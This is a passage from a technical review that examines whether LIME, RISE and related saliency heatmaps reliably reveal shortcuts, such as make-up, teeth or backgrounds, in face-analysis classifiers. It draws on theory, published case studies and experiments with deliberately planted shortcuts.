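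| Feature | Assumed size in pixels | Area compared with a RISE cell | Area compared with a LIME segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye corner | 8 × 8 | 6% | 4% |
| Whole eye | 32 × 12 | 38% | 23% |
| Mouth | 60 × 20 | 117% | 72% |

The eye corner covers a sixteenth of a RISE cell and about a twenty-sixth of a LIME segment. Real superpixels vary in size, and one may fit the corner, but they tend to be large on smooth skin. This low resolution matters for smiles because the skin at the outer corner of the eye wrinkles in a broad smile, and eyeliner and mascara sit in the same place. The heatmap would show the same blob whether the classifier relied on the wrinkles, which are proper evidence of a smile, or on the make-up, which is spurious.

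Even with RISE's random shifts, two points eight pixels apart get almost the same value in every mask, with a correlation of about 0.9. Thousands of masks therefore provide little information about how the two points' effects on the classifier differ.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that smaller grid cells tend to give more precise maps when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. But hiding a smaller cell also changes the classifier's score less. For a classifier that simply adds up evidence, halving the side of each cell means that RISE needs about four times as many masks to measure each cell's effect with the same relative precision.

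*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested finer grids on photographs of manufactured goods, using four networks. It evaluated the maps by removing the highlighted regions and tracking the score, where a lower result is better. Moving from 8 by 8 cells to 16 by 16 made the result worse for all four networks, raising it from 0.656 to 0.989 for one of them. At 32 by 32, only one network did better than at 8 by 8. The study used 50 test pictures for the finer grids and 200 for the coarse one. It did not vary the number of masks, so having too few may partly explain the worse results.

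### Different maps from repeated runs

Both methods draw their masks at random, so two runs on the same face can highlight different regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines the consistency of LIME as the average rank correlation between maps made from the same picture, segments and settings but different random masks. A value of 1 means every run ranks the regions in the same order.

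Reports of LIME's stability differ widely. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and the runs' agreement on the order of the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.889 out of 1. Two versions that fill hidden regions with generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so a more realistic fill can make LIME somewhat less stable. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows one image for which two runs had an overlap below 0.4, even with 16,384 masked copies each. If each run had highlighted five superpixels, they would have shared at most two. That image was chosen to illustrate the problem, whereas the 0.889 average counts only superpixels with large average weights, which are the easiest to rank consistently. *SAM* (2020) also found that LIME maps often change with the random seed and the number of masked copies.

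Tan and colleagues blame the proximity weights. They write the weight of a copy as

exp(−k / ν²)

where k is the number of hidden superpixels and ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25. With ten of 20 superpixels hidden, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰, and with only one hidden it is about 10⁻⁷. Random masks almost never hide so few, so practically no copy counts, and the penalty on large coefficients pushes them all towards zero. This can't be the cause in every version of LIME. In the one that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, a copy with half its superpixels hidden still has a weight of 0.50.

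That version still has ordinary sampling noise. If the scores scatter by 0.2 around the linear model, a coefficient based on 1,000 copies has a standard error of about 0.013. Two segments whose true coefficients differ by 0.01 would then be ranked in the wrong order in roughly three runs out of ten. As with RISE, the noise affects weak shortcuts most, and one could drop out of the top five in one run and return in the next.

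As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose dropping the weights and drawing mostly mild masks. Each superpixel stays visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)), where ν is the bandwidth. They prove that this leads to the same answer as their version of LIME with far fewer copies, but the bandwidth still matters a great deal. At 0.25, only about one copy in 150,000 of a picture with 60 superpixels would have anything hidden, so a few thousand copies would give a blank map that repeats from run to run. At 0.5, the average copy has about one hidden superpixel, which is enough to learn from.

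Brunke and colleagues made three RISE maps of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 32,768 masks per map, four times as many as in the original experiments with the same network. By their criterion, the three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. This 39% depends on their choice of cut-off, which they set at the most common distance between maps. For a photograph of goldfish, the maps disagreed when the masks kept half the cells and agreed when the masks kept a tenth. Petsiuk and colleagues had reported little variation over three runs in average scores on a benchmark, but these averages can stay steady while individual maps change.

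Repeating a run requires only more queries, and an auditor should disregard a red patch that appears in some runs but not others. Agreement between runs is weak evidence on its own that a heatmap is faithful, because an unfaithful heatmap can also be consistent.

### Why a blank region does not prove that a feature is unused

An auditor who sees no colour on the lips would like to conclude that the classifier ignores lipstick. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods, this kind of conclusion can be no more reliable than guessing. The methods in this family have two properties:

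- They are complete, meaning that the values in the heatmap add up to the classifier's score for the photograph minus its average score on a baseline, such as a black image.
- They are linear, meaning that if the classifier simply adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own contribution.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among the features.

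The theorem is about someone who looks only at the heatmap and has to decide whether small changes to a feature would affect the score. However they decide,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest chance, among classifiers that ignore the feature, of correctly calling it unused. Sensitivity is the lowest chance, among classifiers that respond to the feature, of correctly calling it used. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so guessing already achieves a sum of 1.

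The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of small changes being considered, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the photograph and follow straight lines elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of reasonable complexity satisfy this second assumption.

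A single pixel with brightness 0.8 and baseline 0 illustrates the proof. Completeness forces its heatmap value to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. One classifier gives a score of 0.5 at every brightness. Another also gives 0.5 at 0 and at 0.8, but its score climbs steeply between 0.75 and 0.85. The pixel gets a value of zero for both classifiers, although the second is very sensitive to it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that several kinds of explanation, including gradients and SHAP, are uninformative unless one can assume that the classifier is simple or changes only gradually.

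The theorem doesn't cover LIME or RISE, because neither is complete. If a classifier needs to see the whole mouth and the mouth spans four superpixels, LIME's four coefficients add up to about 0.5, although covering the mouth lowers the score by 1. RISE isn't linear either. On the toy face with four regions, its values add up to 2.40, although the whole face scores only 0.80 higher than a blank one, and the mouth's value includes part of the eyes' contribution. Dividing by the average mask value, which is standard and which *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also does, doesn't make the values add up to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that lack the two properties, and RISE among those for which nobody had proved when they are reliable.

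A blank region can be misleading even when the theorem doesn't apply. LIME and RISE use only the classifier's scores on masked copies of the image, so two classifiers that score every copy the same get the same heatmap. For example, a classifier might score a face 0.9 with red lips, 0.9 with a black patch over the lips and 0.4 with bare lips. On a photograph with lipstick, LIME with a black fill would give the lips a coefficient of zero, even though removing the lipstick would cut the score by more than half.

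The theorem describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Every method they tried, including LIME, performed close to chance at detecting whether the score was sensitive to a given pixel. But they used an unusual version of LIME that treated each pixel as a separate feature, added random noise instead of applying masks, and relied on only 100 altered copies for pictures with at least 784 pixels. The result is therefore weak evidence about LIME with superpixels.

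Researchers have suggested changing the suspect feature directly, many times, and recording the score each time. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a classifier sensitive to those pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the score can't change too abruptly.

### Heatmaps that trace the edges of the face

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two ways to detect heatmaps that hardly depend on the classifier. In one, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that stays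 the same through either change can't explain what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed.

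The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. The sharpest edges on a face are around the eyes, nostrils and lips, which viewers expect a face classifier to use, so a map of edges could pass for a good explanation of almost any face classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or RISE in 2018, and their results may not carry over to methods that only query the classifier. If a classifier gives every masked copy the same score, LIME's coefficients are all zero and RISE's map contains only noise from the masks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes query-only methods as closer to faithful than pure gradients, because they measure what the classifier does when evidence is kept or removed.

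A LIME map can look convincing simply because its superpixels follow the edges in the photograph. Even segments picked at random can appear as neat patches in the shape of a lip or an eyebrow. An auditor can check how much of a map's appeal comes from this by highlighting five random segments of the same face and comparing the two pictures.

All these failures can happen by accident, but Hryniewska et al. and Sridhar et al. warn that a developer can also deliberately build a biased model whose explanations make it look unbiased.

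## Case reports from expression, pain and gender classifiers

Researchers who make heatmaps of a working face classifier usually don't know what it relies on. They look at which regions the heatmaps highlight and suggest a reason. A few then vary the suspected cue and check whether the predictions change, but most don't.

### Pain classifiers and the background

Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, trained a network to tell pain from happiness and disgust, aiming to alert nurses when a patient is in pain. In the best of five test rounds, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It mistook 28% of the happy faces for pained ones.

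Weitz and colleagues explained individual photographs with LIME and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share. In two test photographs of a person in pain, LIME's five top superpixels included areas outside the face. Another LIME display marked part of the neck as evidence for the predicted label, and LIME marked hair in pain photographs from a second dataset. The LRP maps mainly marked the eyes, nose and mouth. They conclude from the LIME maps that the network uses areas outside the face, and think this partly explains its low accuracy.

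The training data make a background shortcut quite possible. The pain frames came from recordings in which a device heated the participants' arms, while the happy and disgusted frames came from a separate, posed part of the dataset. If the lighting or seating differed between the two, the background would help predict the label.

The maps are weaker evidence. LIME's display shows five superpixels even when their coefficients are tiny, and grey patches can disturb the score wherever they fall. The two methods also disagree, and Weitz and colleagues show maps for only eight photographs. They could have pasted the background of a happy frame behind a face in pain to see whether the network's prediction changed, but they reported no such test. *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual Disabilities* still cites their study as observing that the network used the background,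 without mentioning that the LRP maps mostly stayed on the face.

Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, put a number on this kind of suspicion. Their network detects eight facial movements that can indicate pain, such as lowering the brows. For each movement they drew a box around the part of the face where it happens, and then calculated

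μ = positive relevance inside the box / positive relevance in the whole picture

Rieger and colleagues used LRP, so their result doesn't directly concern LIME or RISE. Of the 23 averages of μ they report over three datasets, 17 are 0.50 or lower, and the lowest is 0.20. Some maps for lowered brows mark the white background at the bottom of the picture, although the researchers had cropped the photographs to the face. The network still outperformed a standard program on every movement that both could detect. The researchers conclude that the network's decisions are not reasonable given what experts know about faces, and they suspect a bias in the data or overfitting.

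A μ of 0.50 can still mean that the network's relevance is concentrated in the box. If the box covers 15% of the picture, evenly spread relevance would give a μ of 0.15, so 0.50 means that relevance is more than three times as dense inside the box as an even spread would make it. Relevance outside the box may also lie on the face. Some facial movements tend to occur together, so a network could detect lowered brows partly from narrowed eyelids. That would be a kind of shortcut, but a very different one from relying on a white background, and μ does not distinguish between them. Rieger and colleagues did not test whether covering the background changed the predictions.

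### Averaging heatmaps on aligned faces

A single heatmap reflects the pose, the lighting and the superpixels of one photograph. To learn what a classifier uses in general, researchers average the maps of many photographs, and for this the eyes and mouths have to line up. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, proceed as follows:

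1. Make a LIME map of each photograph.
2. Locate 68 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and lips, and add 21 points along the top edge and at the corners of the picture.
3. Join the 89 points into triangles.
4. Stretch each triangle, together with the piece of heatmap inside it, to the shape it has on a standard face.
5. Average the stretched maps pixel by pixel.

*Canonical Saliency Maps* gets the same result with a different method. It fits a 3D face model to each photograph, blacks out one small patch at a time, and records the drop in the score at the matching point on a standard face. The pattern was clear after 100 random photographs and hardly changed after 1,000. The individual maps of its gender classifier varied too much for anyone to notice the eye corners, which stood out in the average map.

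Averaging LIME's maps over 500 photographs shrinks the noise from its random masks by a factor of about 22, but it does not shrink an error that recurs in the same place on every face. If a black patch over the mouth always disturbs the classifier, the average will show a clean and convincing red mouth. *Faces in Focus*, by Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues, gives some reason for caution. It found that in face recognition, averaged maps from two methods derived from RISE often marked areas that had little effect when covered.

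Averaging can also hide a shortcut. If 2% of the photographs carry a sticker on the cheek and the classifier relies on it completely, the cheek gets a value of 1 in those photographs but only about 0.02 in the average. The average omits cues outside the face entirely, because the three-dimensional model in *Canonical Saliency Maps* covers only the face. A watermark in the corner of the picture would not appear, however strongly the classifier depended on it.

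### Similar heatmaps at 89% and 19% accuracy

In *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Ramis, Manresa-Yee and two colleagues applied LIME and RISE to face classifiers. They trained two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG19, to recognise happy, sad and angry faces. On new photographs of people without intellectual disabilities, AlexNet was right 86% of the time and VGG19 89%. On recordings of 12 people with intellectual disabilities, accuracy fell to 46% for AlexNet and 19% for VGG19. VGG19 did worse than the 33% expected from guessing because it labelled 85% of the faces angry.

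The researchers made 24 averaged maps, one for every combination of network, dataset, expression and method. The maps differed between the networks. For sad faces, VGG19's maps mainly marked the eyes, while AlexNet's mainly marked the mouth and nose. The maps barely differed between the two groups of people, even though accuracy was much lower in one group. Someone who saw only VGG19's maps would have had no sign that the network failed on four out of five faces in one of the groups.

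Ramis and colleagues reason that if the networks use the same regions in both groups and still go wrong, the two groups must express the emotions differently. That may be true, but other explanations fit the maps just as well. The photographs of people with disabilities came from video in which caregivers had labelled the moments, so many frames may show a weak or passing expression. The same research group later excluded video frames from its tests for that reason (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the gap in FER*). The camera and lighting may also have differed. In either case, the networks could use the same parts of the face and still misread them.

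The choice of photographs also made the maps more alike. The researchers explained only a "positives subset", a term they do not define. In their later comparison of 12 networks, Gaya-Morey and colleagues use "positives" for photographs that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not. If the earlier paper uses the word the same way, its map for "happy" comes from faces that the network classified as happy, which are selected for having the features that lead it to that label. If the word instead refers to correctly classified photographs, VGG19's maps for people with disabilities cover only the 19% that it classified correctly. Either way, the map for "happy" leaves out happy faces that VGG19 classified as angry, which are the errors an auditor would most want to understand.

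The researchers cropped the faces before training, as many developers do. Cropping removes most background shortcuts, so the maps don't test whether LIME and RISE would have found a background shortcut.

### What agreement between LIME and RISE is worth

Ramis and colleagues compared the LIME and RISE maps by eye, found few differences, and took this as a sign of "high reliability". LIME's maps were sharper than RISE's, but both methods mostly marked the same regions.

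Agreement between LIME and RISE makes some errors less likely. LIME divided each face into about 30 superpixels and RISE used a grid, so a region that both methods mark is unlikely to be marked just because of where a superpixel boundary fell. LIME filled the hidden areas with black and RISE with grey, so agreement also gives a little protection against effects specific to one fill colour. The methods drew their masks separately, so random noise would rarely produce the same red patch in both maps.

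LIME and RISE are not independent checks against most of the other ways a heatmap can mislead, because both hide large parts of the face and average the classifier's scores. If a network reacts badly to any face without a visible mouth, both will mark the mouth, regardless of how the network handles whole faces.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each method wrongly marks the mouth for 20% of the classifiers that don't use it. If the errors were independent, both methods would be wrong for 4% of those classifiers, and agreement between them would be strong evidence. If the errors all came from the shared masking, both would be wrong for 20%, and the second map would add nothing. Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases, but we can't tell where from the study.

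A better second opinion comes from a method that works differently. Weitz and colleagues used LRP, which does not hide parts of the image, and its maps disagreed with LIME's about the background. Disagreement between LIME and RISE is also informative because the two methods are so similar. For sad faces of people with intellectual disabilities, LIME marked the forehead and the area around the nose, while RISE marked the eyes. Ramis and colleagues call this "perhaps one exception". The networks performed badly on this group, which is where an auditor would most need a reliable map.

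### The mouth in twelve expression networks

Gaya-Morey and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They trained each of 12 kinds of network five times to recognize six expressions, then made LIME maps of 100 photographs per expression for every trained network. With 1,000 masked copies per photograph, this took about 36 million queries. Eleven of the 12 kinds were 80% to 84% accurate, and the other was 74% accurate.

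In the maps of the eight deeper kinds, the mouth is prominent for almost every expression, which is compatible with three explanations. The classifiers could be relying on a shortcut such as visible teeth. They could also be using the mouth legitimately, because a closed, level mouth is good evidence against happiness, so hiding it should lower the score for anger or sadness as well. Or the prominence may be an effect of the black fill.

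The researchers compared the maps with masks of the areas that move in each expression, according to the psychologists Friesen and Ekman. They measured overlap by dividing the area that the map and mask share by the total area the two cover. The average was 0.25, which for two regions of equal size means that each shares 40% of its area with the other. The researchers conclude that the networks and people recognise expressions in largely different ways.

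The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. The paper gives no score for a control map, such as a blob at the centre of the face. If a map and a mask each covered a random 40% of the picture, their overlap would also be 0.25. The masks show which muscles move, which are not necessarily what people look at. For happiness, the overlap was only 0.19, the second lowest of the six expressions, although the maps mark the mouth and the researchers describe this as human-like. The overlap is therefore not a reliable test of whether a map is plausible, let alone whether the network uses a shortcut.

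The study does show that networks with similar accuracy can produce different maps. Nearly all of its networks had about the same accuracy, but the shallower ones, trained only on faces, spread their maps over more of the face than the deeper ones, which were first trained on everyday photographs. A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with quite different maps, and possibly quite different shortcuts. The researchers had ruled out some shortcuts by cropping the faces and converting them to greyscale. No network could have learned to use the red of lipstick, though it could still have learned that made-up lips are darker.

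### Frowns, wrinkles and age

The study of age bias by Gaya-Morey and colleagues examines a case where the suspected cue is in the same place as the proper evidence. They trained three networks on AffectNet and tested them on children, adults and people over 60. They replaced LIME with a faster gradient method, which they describe as typically more faithful, so the results concern LIME and RISE only indirectly.

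ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the three networks, scored 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for older people on a measure that combines missed and mistaken detections, where 1 is perfect. The score dropped most for neutral faces. All three networks often misclassified older people's neutral faces as angry or sad.

The averaged maps differed little by age. For neutral, sad and angry faces, they marked much the same regions, namely the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips. The researchers suggest that the networks confuse wrinkles and folds with expressions. This is plausible, since a permanent crease between the eyebrows resembles a frown. But the maps would highlight the forehead whether the network responded to a crease, a lowered brow or the texture of older skin. The researchers also cite work by Grondhuis and colleagues that attributes the difficulty of reading older faces to weakening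 muscles, which would show up in the same regions. Separating these explanations would require smoothing the wrinkles out of a neutral face and checking whether the anger score fell.

The researchers instead changed the training to give more weight to photographs from ages and expressions with few examples. ConvNeXt's score for older people rose to 0.81, while its score for adults stayed about the same. This confirms that the training data contributed to the problem, but it doesn't show that wrinkles were the cue.

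The researchers say that changes in the regions highlighted by the heatmaps help explain the improvement. For sadness, the maps put more weight on the eyebrows and, in older people, on the corners of the mouth. For neutral faces, where the gain was largest, the maps stayed "largely unchanged". The network had clearly learned to treat neutral faces differently using information from the same regions. Heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence, so they can't show a change in how it interprets that evidence.

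### Eye corners and make-up

The gender classifier in *Canonical Saliency Maps* is the only case here in which researchers tested the suspected cue after seeing a surprising heatmap. They trained the network on CelebA and expected the averaged map to mark the mouth, jaw and cheeks, because of facial hair and differences in bone structure, but it mostly marked the outer parts of the eyes. Maps of this kind broke down when the researchers randomised a face network's weights, so they do not merely trace edges.

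The black patch was 15 pixels square, less than a quarter of the area of a RISE cell, so it could locate evidence more precisely. But when it covers the corner of the eye, it hides the eyelashes, the eyelid crease, and any wrinkles or eyeliner, and the map records a single fall in the score for all of them. A smaller patch would not help much, because eyeliner follows the edge of the lid.

The researchers therefore named the cue from their own knowledge. They knew that the celebrities in CelebA often wear make-up, and that eye make-up goes where the map was red. Someone who knew less about the dataset might have proposed long eyelashes or crow's feet, which the map would have supported equally well.

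To test their idea, they collected a few photographs from the internet of people with and without eye make-up. Every man's "male" score fell with make-up, and the women's "female" scores fell by less without it. Some of the changes were large enough to reverse the predicted gender, especially for men of East Asian origin. The difference between the sexes makes sense if make-up is one of several cues, any of which is enough for "female", because a woman without make-up still has the other cues, while a man who puts it on gains one.

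The researchers regard the bias as confirmed. Their test supports this, because they varied the feature they suspected and the scores moved in the expected direction each time. But the test was informal, and they don't report how many photographs they used or the average change in score. Two photographs of one person with and without make-up usually also differ in lighting, expression and retouching, and a person who makes up their eyes often makes up the rest of their face too. Editing a large number of photographs to change only the make-up would deal with most of these objections. So would a comparison with another change, such as new glasses, to show that the score doesn't fall just as far for any alteration near the eyes.

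### A highlighted mouth and visible teeth

Tsangko and colleagues started with a specific facial cue and used labels for visible teeth to compare photographs with and without them. They made no heatmaps. They tested ten vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, and one network trained only on expressions.

Nearly all the models did better when teeth were visible. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 56% correct over the seven expressions on faces with teeth and 45% on faces without. The expression network scored 46% with teeth and 39% without. Because this comparison sorts faces by whether teeth are visible, it can link accuracy to teeth specifically, which a heatmap of the mouth could not.

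It cannot show on its own that the models rely on teeth, because people bare their teeth in strong expressions, which are easier to recognise by any method. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it could see teeth. Where it reported teeth that were not there, its average fell to 33%, and it called most of the faces happy, including all the surprised ones. They interpret this as the model inferring a smile from the teeth and happiness from the smile. The model could also have chosen happiness first and then reported the teeth that go with it. The example reply in their prompt makes this more likely, as it gives "Happiness" first and visible teeth afterwards. Covering or closing the mouth in the same photographs would have been a firmer test.

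Whatever these models do, the teeth counts show that a red mouth reveals little about a classifier. If the mouth forms a single superpixel, for example, a red mouth would not show whether a smile classifier measures if the lip corners turn up or only checks for teeth.

| Photograph | Lip-corner classifier | Teeth classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Open smile | Happy; map marks the mouth | Happy; map marks the mouth |
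| Closed smile | Happy; map marks the mouth | Not happy |
| Frightened face with teeth showing | Not happy | Happy; map marks the mouth |
| Neutral face with closed lips | Not happy | Not happy |

The two classifiers give different answers for the second and third photographs, but whenever either answers "happy", its LIME map marks the mouth. Averaging each classifier's maps over the faces it calls happy would give two equally convincing pictures. Of the 3,500 labelled photographs, the teeth classifier would call 1,744 happy, but only 378 of those are labelled happy. The other 1,366, more than three-quarters, would contribute to an average map with a clean red mouth, which most viewers would take as proof of a reliable smile detector.

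A careful auditor could still catch the teeth classifier by looking at the photographs along with the maps. A frightened face labeled "happy", with the mouth marked red on the map, is a strong hint. But most of that hint comes from the wrong label, which the auditor would see without a heatmap.

### A heatmap as reassurance in deepfake detection

Developers are most tempted to trust a plausible map when they want to rule out a shortcut. In *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, Kirui, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a detector for software-manipulated faces that was right 99.6% of the time on one standard dataset. They note that such a detector might learn compression artefacts or recording conditions instead of the traces of manipulation, and they use Grad-CAM and LIME to check.

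The maps for four pairs of real and fake faces highlight the eyes, nose, mouth and edges of the face. Kirui and colleagues note that manipulation often leaves flaws there, and take the maps as support for their design. They did not test the maps by altering the highlighted regions, although other researchers have run such quantitative tests on deepfake detectors.

The check is badly suited to the concern because compression affects the whole picture, and its traces are most visible beside sharp edges, such as those of the eyes, nose and mouth. A detector that had learned only compression could produce these same maps. The photographs are also close crops, so they show little besides the face for a map to highlight.

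One of the detector's two branches processes the picture itself, and the other processes its frequency spectrum, which records how much fine and coarse detail the whole picture contains. Compression would leave a trace in the spectrum, but Kirui and colleagues applied Grad-CAM only to the branch that processes the picture. LIME tests the whole detector, but each patch it fills in creates new edges, which change the spectrum of the entire picture and make the effect of any one region hard to interpret.

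The paper's training procedure provides better evidence on compression than its heatmaps do. The researchers compressed training photographs at random, which makes compression a less reliable cue for either label. They could also have recompressed the real and fake test pictures with the same settings and measured accuracy again. That would take less work than the heatmaps, and a large drop in accuracy would be strong evidence that the classifier relied on compression.

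### What case reports can establish

A case report can show that a heatmap gave someone an idea worth testing. Here, the heatmap highlighted the eye corners, while the researchers had expected the jaw. A heatmap does not have to be entirely faithful to suggest such an idea, because the later test can correct it.

No collection of such reports can be used to estimate how often heatmaps succeed, because nobody knew beforehand what these networks relied on, so nobody can count the shortcuts that the maps missed or the false alarms they raised. Publication is also selective. If 100 developers inspect their heatmaps and one finds that the classifier relies on make-up, that developer has a result to publish. A developer whose heatmap highlights the mouth, as expected, has no reason to report it, even if the classifier is relying on visible teeth.

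There is even less evidence for LIME and RISE. The pain, expression and deepfake studies that used them did not vary the cues that the maps suggested. The gender study did vary the cue, but it had made its map by moving a single black patch across the face, not by using LIME or RISE.

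## Experiments on classifiers with a known shortcut

Researchers can count the shortcuts that a heatmap misses only if they know which shortcuts the classifier has, so they introduce one deliberately. For example, they could stamp a watermark on every smiling photograph before training a smile classifier, then add the watermark to new, unsmiling faces and check whether the prediction changes to "smiling". If it does, the classifier relies on the watermark, and they can check whether its heatmaps show this.

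A complete experiment also needs a normal classifier and some photographs without the watermark, because each combination answers a different question.

| Classifier | Photograph with the watermark | Photograph without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the watermark | Does the heatmap mark it? | Does anything in the heatmap look wrong? |
| Ignores the watermark | Does the heatmap leave it unmarked? | What does a normal heatmap look like? |

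Few experiments cover all four cases, and most tested gradient methods. Two of the main experiments tested LIME, both on photographs of animals, and none tested RISE.

### Dogs on bamboo and birds on sky

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, the network still gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time.

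The experiment compared heatmaps from 15 methods, including LIME but not RISE, with an ideal map that marks the whole background and none of the animal. The measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the patterns of light and dark in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Across 190 pictures, LIME averaged 0.59. Twelve other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The remaining two scored below 0.1. Both were variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

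The researchers also compared each map with the same method's map of the background alone, with the animal's area blanked out. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and LIME got 0.88. But a method can score well on this comparison just by producing similar maps twice. One SmoothGrad variant scored highest, at 0.98, but got 0.075 against the ideal map. LIME's 0.59 against the ideal map is more informative, though it is hard to judge without the same score for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds.

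Zhou and colleagues dispute the ideal map. They found that a network trained on these pictures could classify accurately from either the background alone or the animal alone. Such a network resembles the classifier that accepts a smile OR a watermark, so a heatmap that marks the dog is not wrong. They also point out that cutting the dog out leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background alone can still reveal the dog.

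Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a network's predictions and heatmaps from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. With plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants said that the heatmaps for the network that relied on the background didn't highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They were more willing to reject a network trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

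These ratings are mildly encouraging for heatmaps, although a highlighted background is about the easiest warning sign to spot. All the participants saw heatmaps of some kind, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the photographs and predictions.

### Labels that force a network to use the shortcut

A network trained on photographs with a planted cue may still use the original subject. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by changing the labels. Applied to faces, their procedure would give each photograph a random label, "smiling" or "not smiling", and then put a watermark on those labelled "smiling". The mouth would no longer predict the label, so a network could only beat guessing by using the watermark. More generally, if each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most

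max(r, 1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right by luck is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, each on two similar bird species and one of five planted changes (blur, brightness, hue, noise or a watermark). Seventy of the networks classified more than 95% of images correctly. For these, nearly all of a good heatmap's total value should fall inside the altered region. The researchers tested LIME with its default settings, SHAP, Grad-CAM, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, but not RISE.

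None of the five methods consistently came close to a perfect score. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its total attribution inside the altered regions. Those regions covered 40% of the picture, so a random map would have scored 40%, and SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. The results also depended heavily on the kind of alteration, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't choose.

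For LIME, this measure is stricter than visual inspection and can give a useful heatmap a middling score. Suppose LIME divides a picture into 60 equal superpixels, and the watermark fills one of them. That superpixel gets a coefficient of 1, and random noise gives the other 59 coefficients an average absolute value of 0.01. Anyone looking at the map would see the watermark at once, but its superpixel would hold only 63% of the total absolute weight.

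The methods often located the watermark area more easily when the mark was present than when its absence was the evidence. A network that has learned to rely on a watermark can use an unmarked corner as evidence for the other class. The correct explanation is then the empty corner, so Zhou and colleagues count that area as part of the altered region even in pictures without the mark. LIME can hide an existing watermark, but painting over an empty corner rarely creates one, so the classifier's score hardly changes and the explanation doesn't highlight the corner. RISE has the same difficulty.

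Zhou and colleagues also varied the visibility of each change, for instance by setting the watermark in type from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP did better on more visible watermarks, but none of the methods was reliable for the less visible changes, which are the ones people most need help to find. The researchers suggest that LIME's segmentation may overlook a faint cue. On a face, LIME could miss subtle eyeliner in the same way, by grouping it with the surrounding skin in one superpixel.

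They also varied the strength of the shortcut by keeping more of the original labels. If r is 0.8, a network can reach 80% accuracy from the bird and 100% from the watermark. The Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, credits each cue with the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds to the other:

- The watermark raises accuracy by 50 points over guessing and by 20 points over the bird alone, an average of 35.
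- The bird raises accuracy by 30 points over guessing and by nothing over the watermark, an average of 15.

The watermark should therefore receive 70% of the attribution. In general it should receive at least 1.5 − r, since a network may use the bird less than it could. Over 120 networks, SHAP's value for the watermark clearly fell as r rose, and plain gradients stayed within the expected range on pictures that had the watermark. Zhou and colleagues report no such result for any other method or kind of change. If a mark is fainter on one classifier's LIME map than on another's, an auditor can't conclude that the first classifier relies on it less.

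### Known shortcuts, unknown shortcuts and false alarms

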